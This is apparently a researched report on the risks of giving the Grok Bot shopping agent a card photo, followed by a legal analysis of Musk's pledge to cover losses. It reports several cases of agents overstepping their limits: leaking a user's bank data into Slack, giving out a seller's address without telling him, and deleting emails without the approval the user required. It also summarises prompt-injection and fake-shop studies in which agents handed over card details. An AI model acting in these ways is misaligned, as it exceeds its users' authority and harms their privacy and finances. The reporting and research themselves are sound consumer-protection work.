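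Reports differ on what caused the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links it to agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's Ukrainian article of 9 October, *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. Both could be true. The shared computer would explain how a bot that could post in Slack also had Mac's bank data, and the mix-up would explain why it posted in that channel.

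The mix-up is the more direct cause, though the evidence for it is second-hand. The mistake may not have required a shared computer, because Cursor makes a connected app available to every bot on the account. A single bot with access to both the bank data and Slack could have made the same mistake. The bot's apology doesn't establish the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation of an error without any record of what caused it.

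The bank connection may have been new. On 26 September, five days before the leak, Musk promoted a feature for linking bank, card and investment accounts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Mac could have used that feature or given the bot access some other way. It is unclear whether SpaceX ever replied to him.

This incident involved no attacker. Mac had given the bot access to his finances for one purpose and to Slack for another, and it posted financial information in Slack. A bot with a card photo and access to Slack or email could leak the card number in the same way. The incident is only partial evidence for that, because a bot might reasonably post a summary of spending but would rarely have a reason to include a full card number in a message. The model might also treat the number as sensitive.

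Meta's agent, Muse, has made similar mistakes. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a keyboard for him in late September. Muse agreed a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account to say that Robb was there. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) reported, based on internal company posts, that Muse had also sent users chats that seemed meant for other people.

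Telling an agent not to share something helps, but agents don't always comply. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes thousands of test runs by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In 19.2% of the runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how often Grok Bot would overstep while shopping.

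The same article recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it started deleting them. Her inbox was apparently so large that the instruction dropped out of the model's working memory. A user who writes "never show anyone this card" at the start of a long chat could have the same problem. Cursor recommends backing up such limits with approvals and Auto Review rules.

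### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page or message that an AI agent mistakes for instructions. It works because a model receives its user's request and the page's text in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. If a product review included a line asking for the shopper's card number, a person would ignore it, but an agent might treat it as a step in the purchase.

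A successful attack does more damage when the agent has read a photo of your card, because the agent can then type the card number into any form it finds. If the agent had only a product name and a delivery address, no instructions on a page could make it reveal the number.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025). They placed posts on Reddit that led a commercial web agent, while it was shopping, to a site they controlled. The site asked for the user's card details, and the agent gave them away in all ten trials. Ten trials of one scenario can't show how often such attacks succeed, and the researchers had designed the scenario to work. But the experiment showed that an agent could hand over a card number without anyone breaking into its maker's systems.

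*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of a browser agent, describes a broader test with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added protections for browsing, and 11.2% afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model with better protections, in a separate test where the attacker could adapt and try repeatedly.

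These percentages apply only when an agent meets an attack. The risk per purchase also depends on how many pages contain one. Most shop pages presumably contain none, so the risk in any single purchase is probably far below 1% for a well-protected agent. But an attacker can plant the same text on thousands of pages and needs only a few agents to follow it.

The figures also may not apply to Grok Bot. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and there appears to be no comparable public test of Grok Bot. Its users can't check which model handles a task, so they couldn't look up that model's test results even if any existed.

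Musk's AI company, xAI, has received warnings about this kind of attack before. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (December 2024) described research showing that prompt injection could make the Grok chatbot leak information. The researcher had reported the problems to xAI, which closed all the reports as "Informational". That was a different product, and xAI had not yet joined SpaceX or Cursor, so the episode is weak evidence about how well Grok Bot resists such attacks now.

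### Fake shops

An agent can lose its user's money to a fake shop while making an ordinary purchase. The shop advertises a product at a good price and waits for someone to pay. Its owner can then keep the money, send nothing, and use or sell the card details.

For *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built an imitation of Walmart's site and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the payment to the user. Guardio didn't publish a success rate. It started Comet on the fake site, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have found and chosen that shop by itself.

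Musk's advice to have the bot hunt for the best deal could make this more likely, because a shop that never ships anything can always offer the lowest price. His advice to avoid Amazon could have the same effect. Many other shops are safe, but leaving out the largest and most familiar one gives the bot more chances to end up at an unfamiliar one.

An agent could also be better than a person at avoiding fake shops. It can check a domain's age, read reviews and compare the returns policy with those of other sites faster than most people could. It is unclear whether Grok Bot does this without being told to.

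A temporary card from Link would limit the loss to the approved amount, whereas a fake shop could reuse the details from a photo.

### Has a card leak "never happened yet"?

Musk wrote in his pledge of 15 October that a card leak had "never happened yet". No public evidence contradicts him if he meant card numbers. The bot exposed Mac's balances, spending and card repayments, but apparently not the card itself. Musk's Lego screenshots showed part of a card number, but he posted those himself.

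Musk's statement is still less reassuring than it sounds. He ruled out one kind of leak shortly after the bot had caused a closely related one, and Mac's story had already been in the press for eight days. A customer deciding whether to trust the bot with a card would reasonably want to know about both.

Grok Bot had also been available for only about nine weeks, and only four and a half days had passed since Musk told people to send it photos of their cards. Thieves often wait before using a stolen card number, and cardholders may not check their statements until the end of the month. A photo leaked on 11 October might not have led to a fraudulent charge by the 15th.

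Even SpaceX would struggle to count leaked card numbers. If the bot gave a card number to a fake shop, the company's logs might show an ordinary purchase. The cardholder would see a strange charge some time later, and could rarely tell which of the many businesses that had handled the card had leaked it. Nobody outside SpaceX seems to have published a count either.

A record without leaks also means little unless people know how many purchases it covers. If each purchase has the same small probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* purchases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper limit when they have observed no cases. After 3,000 purchases without a leak, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Musk did not say how many purchases there had been. The calculation also assumes that someone would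 have noticed every leak.

### Is it any worse than giving the card to a shop?

People already give their card numbers to dozens of businesses. Diners in the United States let a waiter take the card out of sight, customers read their numbers over the phone, and many shops store cards for years. Most of those transactions cause no trouble. The *Nilson Report*, a trade publication on card payments, put worldwide card fraud losses for 2023 at about $34 billion, or less than seven cents for every $100 spent.

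Card issuers also usually refund fraudulent charges, and they can replace a stolen number in a few days. Robb can't replace his home address so easily, and Mac can't make his colleagues forget his bank balance. So a card number is one of the less damaging secrets an agent could leak. *Smashing Security podcast #491* (Cluley, 2026) described a more serious case, in which Bank of America warned customers not to give AI assistants their banking passwords.

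This is a good argument against treating a card photo as a catastrophe, but a weaker one for sending it. A shop normally receives the card for its own sales and has to discard the security code, and many shops never handle the number because a payment company runs the checkout form. Grok Bot may keep both the number and the code while it visits websites that anyone could have written, often with access to the user's email and other accounts. Sending the photo adds to the risks the customer already accepts, and there are safer ways to pay through the same bot.

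Refunds may also be less certain when the customer's own agent made the payment. Issuers are used to charges by thieves, but *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky" when an AI agent makes the mistake. Even a full refund doesn't make up for the time spent disputing charges and updating the card number with every subscription. With a debit card, the money comes out of the customer's bank account, and rent or bills may fall due before it is returned.

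### Which precautions help

The most effective precaution is to keep the real card number from the bot, for example by using a temporary card from Link. The chat then contains no card number worth stealing after the purchase, but a temporary card doesn't make the bot choose a better shop or keep other information private.

| Danger | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Pay without a photo. If one is already in a chat, delete the conversation, workspace copies and the original on the phone, and replace the card. | The company may keep copies that users can't see. |
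| Disclosure to the wrong people | Don't connect work chat or email to an account that handles personal finances. Require approval for outgoing messages. | The user may approve a message without noticing where it is going. |
| Prompt injection | Use a temporary card. Require approval for purchases, and connect only the accounts the task needs. | A page could still influence what the bot buys or reveal other data. |
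| Fake shops | Name the shops the bot may use, or check the web address before it pays. Use a temporary card. | The shop can keep the approved amount. |

An approval rule is safer than an instruction in the chat, though it still depends on Auto Review. Companies on Cursor's Enterprise plan can also restrict which websites their bots may reach. Ordinary customers don't have that control, so they have to name the shops in their request and check which sites the bot visits.

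If someone has already sent a photo, replacing the card is more reliable than hunting for copies, because the issuer can cancel the old number wherever it is stored. People who would rather keep the card can turn on alerts for every transaction. These don't prevent fraud, but they would reveal an unfamiliar charge within minutes, whatever its cause.

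## What did Musk promise, and is SpaceX bound by it?

Musk's pledge to cover purchase mistakes and card leaks conflicts with Grok Bot's written terms, which put almost all of that risk on the customer. SpaceX doesn't appear to have confirmed the pledge or paid anyone because of it. A customer who read Musk's post and then lost money would have a reasonable legal claim, but the terms might limit it to as little as $100. SpaceX could easily afford to pay for ordinary mistakes, so it may choose to, but a leak of many cards at once would cost far more.

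### The August and October promises

Musk first made such a promise on 26 August 2026. Teslaconomics, a popular X account about Tesla and SpaceX, had posted about giving Grok Bot access to a bank account so that it could monitor spending, make transfers, settle bills and spot suspicious charges, an idea the user's partner strongly opposed. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User Willing to Give* (2026) quotes Musk's reply: "Try it out. If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole."

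Musk made the October pledge in reply to the user who had booked a flight by sending a photo of his card. The user had found the airline's website confusing and thought the bot had saved him a lot of time, according to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), an Argentine report. Musk said this "works well" and that if the bot "makes a mistake with a purchase or leaks your card", then "SpaceX will make you whole."

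The August promise covers more kinds of error than the October one, because a bot can "mess up" a bank transfer or a bill as well as a purchase. But Musk made it to one person about one plan. Although he was also replying to one person in October, he described a general rule and named the company that would pay.

Neither promise fits every loss. A user whose bot sends the rent to the wrong account could rely only on the August wording. The October pledge wouldn't have helped Shane Mac after the Slack leak, because the leak involved no purchase. The August wording might have, but that kind of harm is hard to value in money.

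### What the wording leaves open

Musk didn't say what counts as a mistake. Some cases are easy to classify, but many errors by a shopping agent result partly from a vague request or a careless approval.

| What happens | Does the October pledge cover it? |
|---|---|
| The user asks for Friday and the bot books Thursday. | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| The bot picks the wrong date and the user approves the payment without noticing. | Unclear, because both made a mistake |
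| The user asks for a cheap flight and gets one with a nine-hour layover. | Probably not, unless the user had ruled that out |
| The bot pays more than another shop charges. | Probably not, although Musk had advertised the best deal |
| The bot pays a fake shop, which then reuses the card. | Probably, as a mistake, a leak or both |
| The bot transfers money to the wrong account. | No, but the August promise might |

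The size of the payment is also uncertain. If the bot books the $284 flight to Denver for the wrong day and the airline charges $120 to change it, SpaceX would owe at least $120. If the user only notices at the airport and has to buy a new ticket for $450, making them whole would presumably mean paying for that ticket, and perhaps for a lost hotel night. SpaceX might object that a careful customer would have read the confirmation email.

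The Brazilian outlet Jornal 24 Horas (2026), in *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok*, notes that Musk didn't mention any limits or say whether SpaceX would replace money stolen after a leak. The report describes the refunds as immediate, but Musk gave no timetable. He also didn't explain how to make a claim, who would decide it, or whether customers must first ask the shop or their bank for a refund.

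The pledge has no end date. SpaceX could probably withdraw it for future purchases, but might have to do so publicly, with another post by Musk on X. In *Shuey v. United States* (1875), a case about a reward for a fugitive, the US Supreme Court held that the government could withdraw a public offer by announcing the withdrawal as widely as it had announced the offer.

### Has SpaceX confirmed the pledge or paid anyone?

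SpaceX had not confirmed the pledge when RedUSERS reported on it on 15 October, though the company had had little time to respond. Jornal 24 Horas found no mention of the policy in Grok's terms that day, and no reports of payouts.

SpaceX had several later opportunities to turn the pledge into a formal guarantee and appears not to have taken them. SpaceXSI revised its consumer terms on 27 October, twelve days after the pledge, and still made users responsible for what its agents do. Cursor's terms for Grok Bot contained a similar rule in late November. Cursor's help section on Grok Bot refunds covers only subscriptions and usage charges.

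As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of a claims process or a payout. This doesn't mean SpaceX has refused anyone. A customer who got $200 back might not mention it publicly, and perhaps nobody has asked to be repaid.

Musk's record with such promises is mixed. Earlier in 2026, xAI offered employees $420 each for their tax returns, to use as training data for Grok. Two months later it still hadn't paid them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). But Musk also promised in 2023 that X would fund the legal bills of people whose employers had treated them unfairly over their posts, and X did fund the actor Gina Carano's lawsuit against Disney. Neither example involved customers' purchases, so both are weak evidence about what SpaceX would do here.

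### What the Grok Bot Terms say about mistakes

Under section 2.2 of the Grok Bot Terms, customers authorise everything the bot does within the access they have given it, including actions it starts on its own. They are responsible for setting suitable permissions, approval requirements and spending limits. Someone who sends the bot a photo of their card and asks it to book a flight has plainly authorised a purchase. If the bot books the wrong flight, Cursor could argue that the customer authorised that purchase too, because the bot was acting within its access.

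In Section 2.3, Cursor describes approval controls and automated review as "aids only" and accepts no liability when they fail to stop an action. Customers must also use "appropriate human review" before they allow financial transactions. A customer who sends the bot a card photo and lets it complete a purchase without review may therefore be breaking the contract.

Section 2.4 makes the customer solely responsible for the bot's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The provider is liable only to the extent that its own gross negligence or willful misconduct directly caused the loss.

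Gross negligence is much harder to prove than carelessness. Texas law, which governs Cursor's contract, generally defines it as knowing of an extreme risk of serious harm and going ahead with conscious indifference. Buying a ticket for the wrong day clearly wouldn't qualify, but a leak of card details might if the company had known that its storage was insecure and left it that way.

Customers have slightly more protection against a leak than against a bad purchase. Section 2.4 does not change the provider's obligations on personal data under the main contract, and a card number linked to a named customer is presumably personal data. So if the number leaked from Cursor's servers, the customer might have a claim without proving gross negligence.

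### Do the terms allow card photos at all?

Musk may have encouraged customers to break Cursor's rules. Section 1.5 of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, the main contract, bars customers from sending information that has special legal protection, such as data regulated by PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the restriction to June 2025, more than a year before Grok Bot's launch, and describes it as a ban on prompts with payment data. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, also reads it as a ban on submitting payment card data.

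The clause is somewhat narrower than those summaries, and it isn't clear that PCI DSS covers a photo of a cardholder's own card. Cursor would also look inconsistent if it enforced the clause strictly, because Grok Bot has a place to save cards. But a customer would find it harder to defend posting a photo in the chat than saving a card in Vault. If a customer sued over a leaked photo, Cursor could argue that the customer had broken the contract first. It could also try to recover its own costs, because section 13 requires customers to cover losses from their violations.

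Cursor accepts no liability "whatsoever" for beta services, so it has another defence if Grok Bot still counted as a beta product on 15 October. Grok Bot was in beta at launch, but it is unclear whether it still was after SpaceXSI had added the bot to its main subscription plans. A customer could also point to the Grok Bot Terms, which are more specific and provide for some liability.

### Which contract applied on 15 October?

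Cursor does not date the Grok Bot Terms. The wording above was online on 24 November, and some clauses may have differed when Musk made the pledge.

The Grok Bot Terms were certainly part of the contract by then. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 4 September Cursor added a sentence to its main terms that made use of Grok Bot subject to the Grok Bot Terms. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* has the same text for the main terms on 4 September and 21 October, so that version almost certainly applied on 15 October. RedUSERS also reported on the day of the pledge that SpaceX held users responsible for their agents' actions. The basic rule was therefore probably the same in October as in November.

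SuperGrok subscribers use Grok Bot through a Cursor account that they link to their subscription. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026) recorded this arrangement as early as 21 August. Cursor's terms therefore probably cover what the bot does for them, while a separate contract with SpaceXSI covers their subscription.

In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, the user yu-iskw assumed that xAI's terms applied to the bot. According to a reply on Cursor's behalf, data handling instead follows the customer's Cursor account. The reply didn't discuss liability, so it is only indirect evidence of whose terms govern it.

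It is less clear which company has a contract with customers on the newer plan, The X Subscription. It might be SpaceXSI, Cursor or both, because these customers don't need to link anything and SpaceXSI's policy covers their refunds. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms of 27 October, also cover additional products offered with its service.

X has its own terms, dated 9 October, but they probably add little to a dispute over a purchase. They cover the use of the social network and the version of Grok built into it, and Grok Bot is a separate app. X doesn't become responsible for the pledge just because a customer read it there.

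The choice of contract affects the maximum payment more than the basic rule.

| Document | Who bears the loss from a wrong purchase | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's pledge | SpaceX | None stated |
| Grok Bot Terms | The customer, except for the provider's gross negligence or willful misconduct | None stated, but the main contract has one |
| Cursor's main terms | The customer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
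| SpaceXSI's consumer terms | The customer | The amount paid or $100, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |

A customer who had paid for six months of Cursor Ultra at $200 a month could recover up to $1,200 under Cursor's limit. A SuperGrok subscriber with a linked account might get no more than $100, because the limit counts only money paid to Cursor.

### The case for an enforceable offer

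A company can bind itself by making a promise to the public. The best-known example is the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893). The company sold a device that puffed carbolic acid into the user's nose. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the device three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

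Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the reward. The company argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously, and that she had never told the company she was accepting its offer. The Court of Appeal ruled for her because the deposit showed that the company meant what it said, and because people could accept such an offer just by using the product.

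In a unilateral contract, one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something. A Grok Bot user could argue that Musk offered compensation and that they accepted by letting the bot buy something. SpaceX benefits from the extra use, while the user takes a risk they might otherwise have avoided. Texas courts recognise such contracts. In *Vanegas v. American Energy Services* (2009), employees said their company had promised them a share of the proceeds if they stayed until it was sold. The Texas Supreme Court held that staying was enough to make the promise enforceable.

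A user would normally need to have known about the pledge before buying. The man who booked the flight had already bought his ticket when Musk replied, and a promise made in return for something already done usually isn't binding. People who read the exchange and then used the bot would have a better claim than he would, unless he used it again.

SpaceX could reply that the smoke ball company asked its customers to do something specific, while Musk only commented on a purchase. SpaceX also hasn't deposited any money. But Musk's other posts weaken that reply. In August he told a user to try the bot, and less than five days before the pledge he urged his followers to send it photos of their cards, as Landymore reported. A reader could reasonably see the pledge as a further reason to do so.

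### The case that it was only advertising

American courts usually treat an advertisement as an invitation to do business, which does not bind the company. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a television commercial showed a teenager arriving at school in a Harrier fighter jet, with a caption pricing the jet at 7 million Pepsi Points. John Leonard sent in 15 points and a cheque for about $700,000 to buy the rest. Such a jet cost about $23 million.

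A federal court in New York ruled against him. It held that no reasonable person would have thought PepsiCo was really offering a fighter jet, and that there was no signed written agreement. The judge distinguished the commercial from reward offers such as the one in *Carlill*, in which a company wants readers to perform a particular act.

SpaceX could argue that Musk was making a casual remark on a social network where he often jokes and exaggerates. But the comparison with PepsiCo is poor, because refunding a botched $284 ticket is not absurd and many companies offer similar guarantees. Musk also put the promise in writing under his own name, and customers could reasonably assume that SpaceX's chief executive had the authority to make it.

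SpaceX's better argument is that the pledge is too vague to enforce, since Musk left out the limits and the claims procedure. That would be a good defence in a borderline case, such as the flight with the long layover, but it is less convincing when the bot plainly buys the wrong thing. The smoke ball company also did not say how long its protection lasted, and the English judges gave its offer a reasonable meaning. A court could probably do the same with Musk's pledge, because "make whole" is a familiar measure of compensation.

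The customer therefore has the better argument on whether Musk made an offer. SpaceX's written terms are a more serious obstacle to the customer's claim.

### Can the written terms cancel the promise?

Courts usually give a complete written contract priority over earlier informal promises on the same subject. Someone who read the pledge and then signed up for Grok Bot would therefore have difficulty relying on it. A customer who signed up before 15 October could argue that the later pledge changed the contract, but they would still have to show that they gave something in return, perhaps by continuing to use the bot.

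SpaceXSI's terms of 27 October address promises like Musk's by excluding from the agreement any statements between a customer and the company's employees or representatives. Earlier terms may have had the same clause. But Musk posted publicly in reply to another person, which isn't clearly a statement between SpaceXSI and the customer. He also promised that SpaceX, a different company, would pay. The October terms recognise additional written agreements, so a customer could argue that the pledge was one.

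A customer might also argue that Musk had amended the Grok Bot Terms. Changes that don't harm customers take effect "upon posting or other notice", and a promise of compensation doesn't harm them. This argument is weak, because the power to change the terms belongs to the bot's provider, and Musk never mentioned the terms.

Even a customer who proved that the pledge was binding might not recover the full loss. Cursor's limit of six months' fees or $100 also applies to its affiliates and covers every claim relating to the service. SpaceX owns Cursor, so it could accept that the promise was valid and still offer $100.

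The customer would answer that a promise to make someone whole is worthless if the company can stop at $100. When a specific promise conflicts with a general clause, courts often give the specific promise priority. The Grok Bot Terms also state that they create no contract between the customer and the provider's affiliates. A court might find it unfair for SpaceX to use Cursor's contract as protection while denying any obligations under it. The outcome is hard to predict, and whether the $100 limit applies could easily decide how much a customer gets.

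### Relying on the promise

Even if the pledge never became a contract, a customer who relied on it could also ask a court to enforce it under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. In Texas, the customer must show that there was a promise, that the person making it could foresee that others would rely on it, and that the customer relied on it and was harmed as a result.

Suppose a customer who had been paying through Link read the pledge and switched to sending a photo of their card. If the bot then gave the card to a fake shop, the customer could argue that they had given up a safer method because of Musk. He could hardly say the switch was unexpected, since he had recommended sending a photo. A court would normally award only what the customer had lost by relying on him, which here might be the whole fraudulent charge.

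SpaceX would have two good replies. Texas courts generally don't allow this kind of claim when a valid contract already covers the subject, and the Grok Bot Terms deal directly with purchase mistakes. SpaceX could also argue that the customer was unreasonable to trust a one-line post over terms they had accepted.

A customer who relied on a company's statement can sometimes win even when the company's written policy contradicts it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The case involved false information rather than a promise about the future, and it doesn't bind Texas courts, but its reasoning could help a customer who relied on Musk's promise.

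### Deceptive advertising

Consumer law offers another route, whether or not Musk made a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. A promise to cover losses would probably count as important to someone deciding whether to send a card photo. The FTC has long held that small print can't correct a misleading headline claim. But individual customers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they would have to wait for the agency to act.

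Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act gives consumers a more direct remedy. It bars businesses from claiming that an agreement or guarantee gives customers rights that it doesn't. Courts can award up to three times the economic loss if the business acted knowingly. Consumers can give up their rights under the act only under narrow conditions, including having their own lawyer. Clicking "accept" on Cursor's terms wouldn't be enough, so Cursor's $100 limit might not apply to such a claim.

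SpaceX hasn't publicly refused to pay anyone, which weakens both routes. If it compensates customers who ask, Musk's statement wasn't misleading, whatever the terms say. Even a refusal might not be enough, because the Texas Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Ace Sign* (1996) that failing to keep a promise is not in itself a deceptive practice. A customer would have a stronger case with evidence that SpaceX didn't intend to pay when Musk made the pledge. The unchanged terms of 27 October are some evidence of that, but SpaceX may just have been slow to update them.

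### What a claim would involve

A customer who lost money would probably start by writing to Cursor's or SpaceXSI's support team. They would need proof of their instructions to the bot, what it bought and what the mistake cost them. A copy of Musk's post, with the date they read it, would help show they had relied on it.

Going to court could be difficult. Cursor replaced private arbitration with lawsuits on 13 August, according to ConductAtlas. Customers must sue individually in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas, within one year for federal claims and two years for state claims. These rules also cover disputes with Cursor's US affiliates, so SpaceX would try to use them too.

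Someone in Maine who had lost $200 would spend more than that on a trip to Fort Worth. Texas justice courts hear disputes of up to $20,000 and let people appear without a lawyer, but a customer might still have to travel. A claim for several thousand dollars would be more practical to pursue.

European customers may be better off. SpaceXSI's consumer terms provide for Irish law and Irish courts, and preserve the consumer rights that a contract can't remove. Irish courts also accept the principle from *Carlill*. These terms may not cover every Grok Bot customer in Europe, because some have a contract with Cursor.

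### What would the pledge cost SpaceX?

SpaceX could pay for occasional mistakes without noticing the cost. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, double the number in September, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reported from the company's earnings call. Nobody has published the bot's error rate, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that one user in 1,000 loses $200 each month:

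- 800,000 ÷ 1,000 = 800 users with a loss
- 800 × $200 = $160,000 a month

That is 20 cents per user, compared with $30 for the cheapest current plan that includes the bot. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, much of it from renting out data centres. The payouts would be less than 0.01% of the division's average monthly revenue of about $2.5 billion.

The true cost could be lower, because many users are businesses that may never shop with the bot. It could also be much higher. If one user in 100 lost $200 each month, the bill would be $1.6 million a month, or $2 per user. False claims could add to it, since SpaceX might struggle to tell real mistakes from customers changing their minds. Musk wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", so the company may not welcome even small additional costs.

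In a mass leak, the losses would all come at once. If thieves obtained the cards of 200,000 users and spent $500 on each, the total would be $100 million, about what the ordinary mistakes in the first example would cost over 52 years. For all 800,000 users, the total would be $400 million, close to the AI division's third-quarter operating profit of $431 million.

SpaceX might not have to pay all of that under the pledge. Card issuers would probably refund many of the charges, which would reduce customers' losses, but the issuers might then try to recover the money from SpaceX. Some users also won't have given the bot a card.

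The pledge is least dependable for the losses SpaceX would find hardest to cover. Refunding a few hundred wrong purchases a month would cost less than the bad publicity from refusing. After a leak affecting 800,000 customers, the company would have a strong financial reason to rely on its written terms instead. Under those terms, it would owe at most $100 per customer, or $80 million in total, and the ban on class actions would require each customer to sue separately.

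## Who bears the loss without the promise?

If a thief uses a leaked card number, American law puts most of the loss on the card issuer, which often passes it on to the shop. But the customer will probably have to pay if Grok Bot itself buys the wrong thing, because they chose to give the bot their card. No court or regulator seems to have decided such a case, and lawyers see arguments on both sides.

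### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, defines unauthorized use as use by another person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and "from which the cardholder receives no benefit" (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, 2014).

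A cardholder who asks someone to buy a ticket gives that person actual authority to buy it and, by implication, to pay the taxes on it. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct would lead a shop to believe that the buyer has permission, even if the buyer doesn't.

The limit on a cardholder's liability for online fraud is usually zero. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1026.12*, an issuer can't charge the cardholder anything when someone without authority orders online using only details from the card. These details can include the expiry date and security code, so the rule fits a leaked card photo well.

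Customers can also dispute a charge as a billing error. This procedure covers unauthorized charges, wrong amounts, and goods or services that the customer didn't accept or the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The customer must write to the issuer within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. In the meantime, the customer can withhold the disputed amount.

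If the card issuer sides with the customer, it removes the charge and usually recovers the money through a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the card network. The shop's bank returns the money and takes it from the shop.

The $50 limit also protects businesses, although a company with at least ten employee cards can agree to more liability. The billing-error procedure applies only to consumer credit, so a company whose Grok Bot orders office supplies has fewer rights than someone shopping for themselves.

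### Debit cards

Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. The customer's liability for unauthorized transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem, according to the regulation's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR).

| When the customer tells the bank | The most they can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
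| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sent the statement | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Also any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a customer who wrote the PIN on the card keeps the same protection. A bank therefore couldn't make a customer bear more of the loss from a theft just because they had sent a photo of the card to a chatbot.

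The $50 and $500 limits were designed for a lost or stolen card. If a thief has copied only the number, the bank may treat the payment as made without an "access device", the regulation's term for a card or code. In that case, a customer who reports the payment within 60 days of the statement owes nothing.

Regulation E gives debit card customers no equivalent of the right to dispute goods that never arrive, so they have to rely on the card network's chargeback rules and their bank's willingness to use them. Visa and Mastercard have zero-liability policies that usually remove even the $50 liability for unauthorized charges, but both networks expect cardholders to take care of their cards.

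### Does sending the card give the bot authority?

If a customer lets Grok Bot buy a flight and it buys the wrong one, it is unclear whether card law treats the purchase as the customer's own. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* predicts disputes in which the customer calls the charge unauthorized while the bank and the seller call it valid.

The CFPB's commentary favours the bank. If a relative or coworker borrows a card and goes beyond what the cardholder allowed, the cardholder is liable until they tell the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* describes a similar exception for debit card customers who hand over their card and give permission to make payments.

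Courts have applied this principle to large sums. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its card to buy fuel only for certain flights, but he charged about $89,000 for others. A federal appeals court held that the company had given him apparent authority by handing over the card.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, extends this reasoning to AI. Goodwin considers the question between customer and bank "largely settled": customers who give their credentials to a person or an AI are responsible for what follows, unless they have withdrawn permission or the bank has broken its own security procedures. The firm sees much more uncertainty in disputes between customers and the companies that provide the agents.

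Customers may also struggle to show that they received no benefit. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), a note for banks, identifies this as an obstacle for debit card claims. If a bot orders the wrong Lego set, for example, the customer still receives a product. The issuer's investigation would probably count against the customer too. The CFPB suggests checking where the goods went and whether the purchase fits the customer's habits, and a bot's mistaken order would normally go to the customer's own address.

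The customer could reply that they gave permission for a flight on Friday, not Thursday. That is a reasonable argument about actual authority but a weaker one about apparent authority, because the airline received an ordinary order with the correct card details.

They could also point out that the rule about lending a card refers to a "person", and Grok Bot is software. But this argument could backfire, because if the bot is only a tool, like a browser, the customer has used the card themselves, and a cardholder's own purchase is never unauthorized.

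Lande asks whether a customer whose agent bought 260 chicken nuggets had been tricked into sharing their card by the premise that the agent would never make such a purchase. The CFPB counts a purchase as unauthorized if someone obtained the card by fraud. But an agent's maker commits fraud only if it knowingly deceives the customer, and an agent can make mistakes even when its maker has been honest. The fraud rule fits prompt injection better, because there a criminal tricks the bot into making the purchase.

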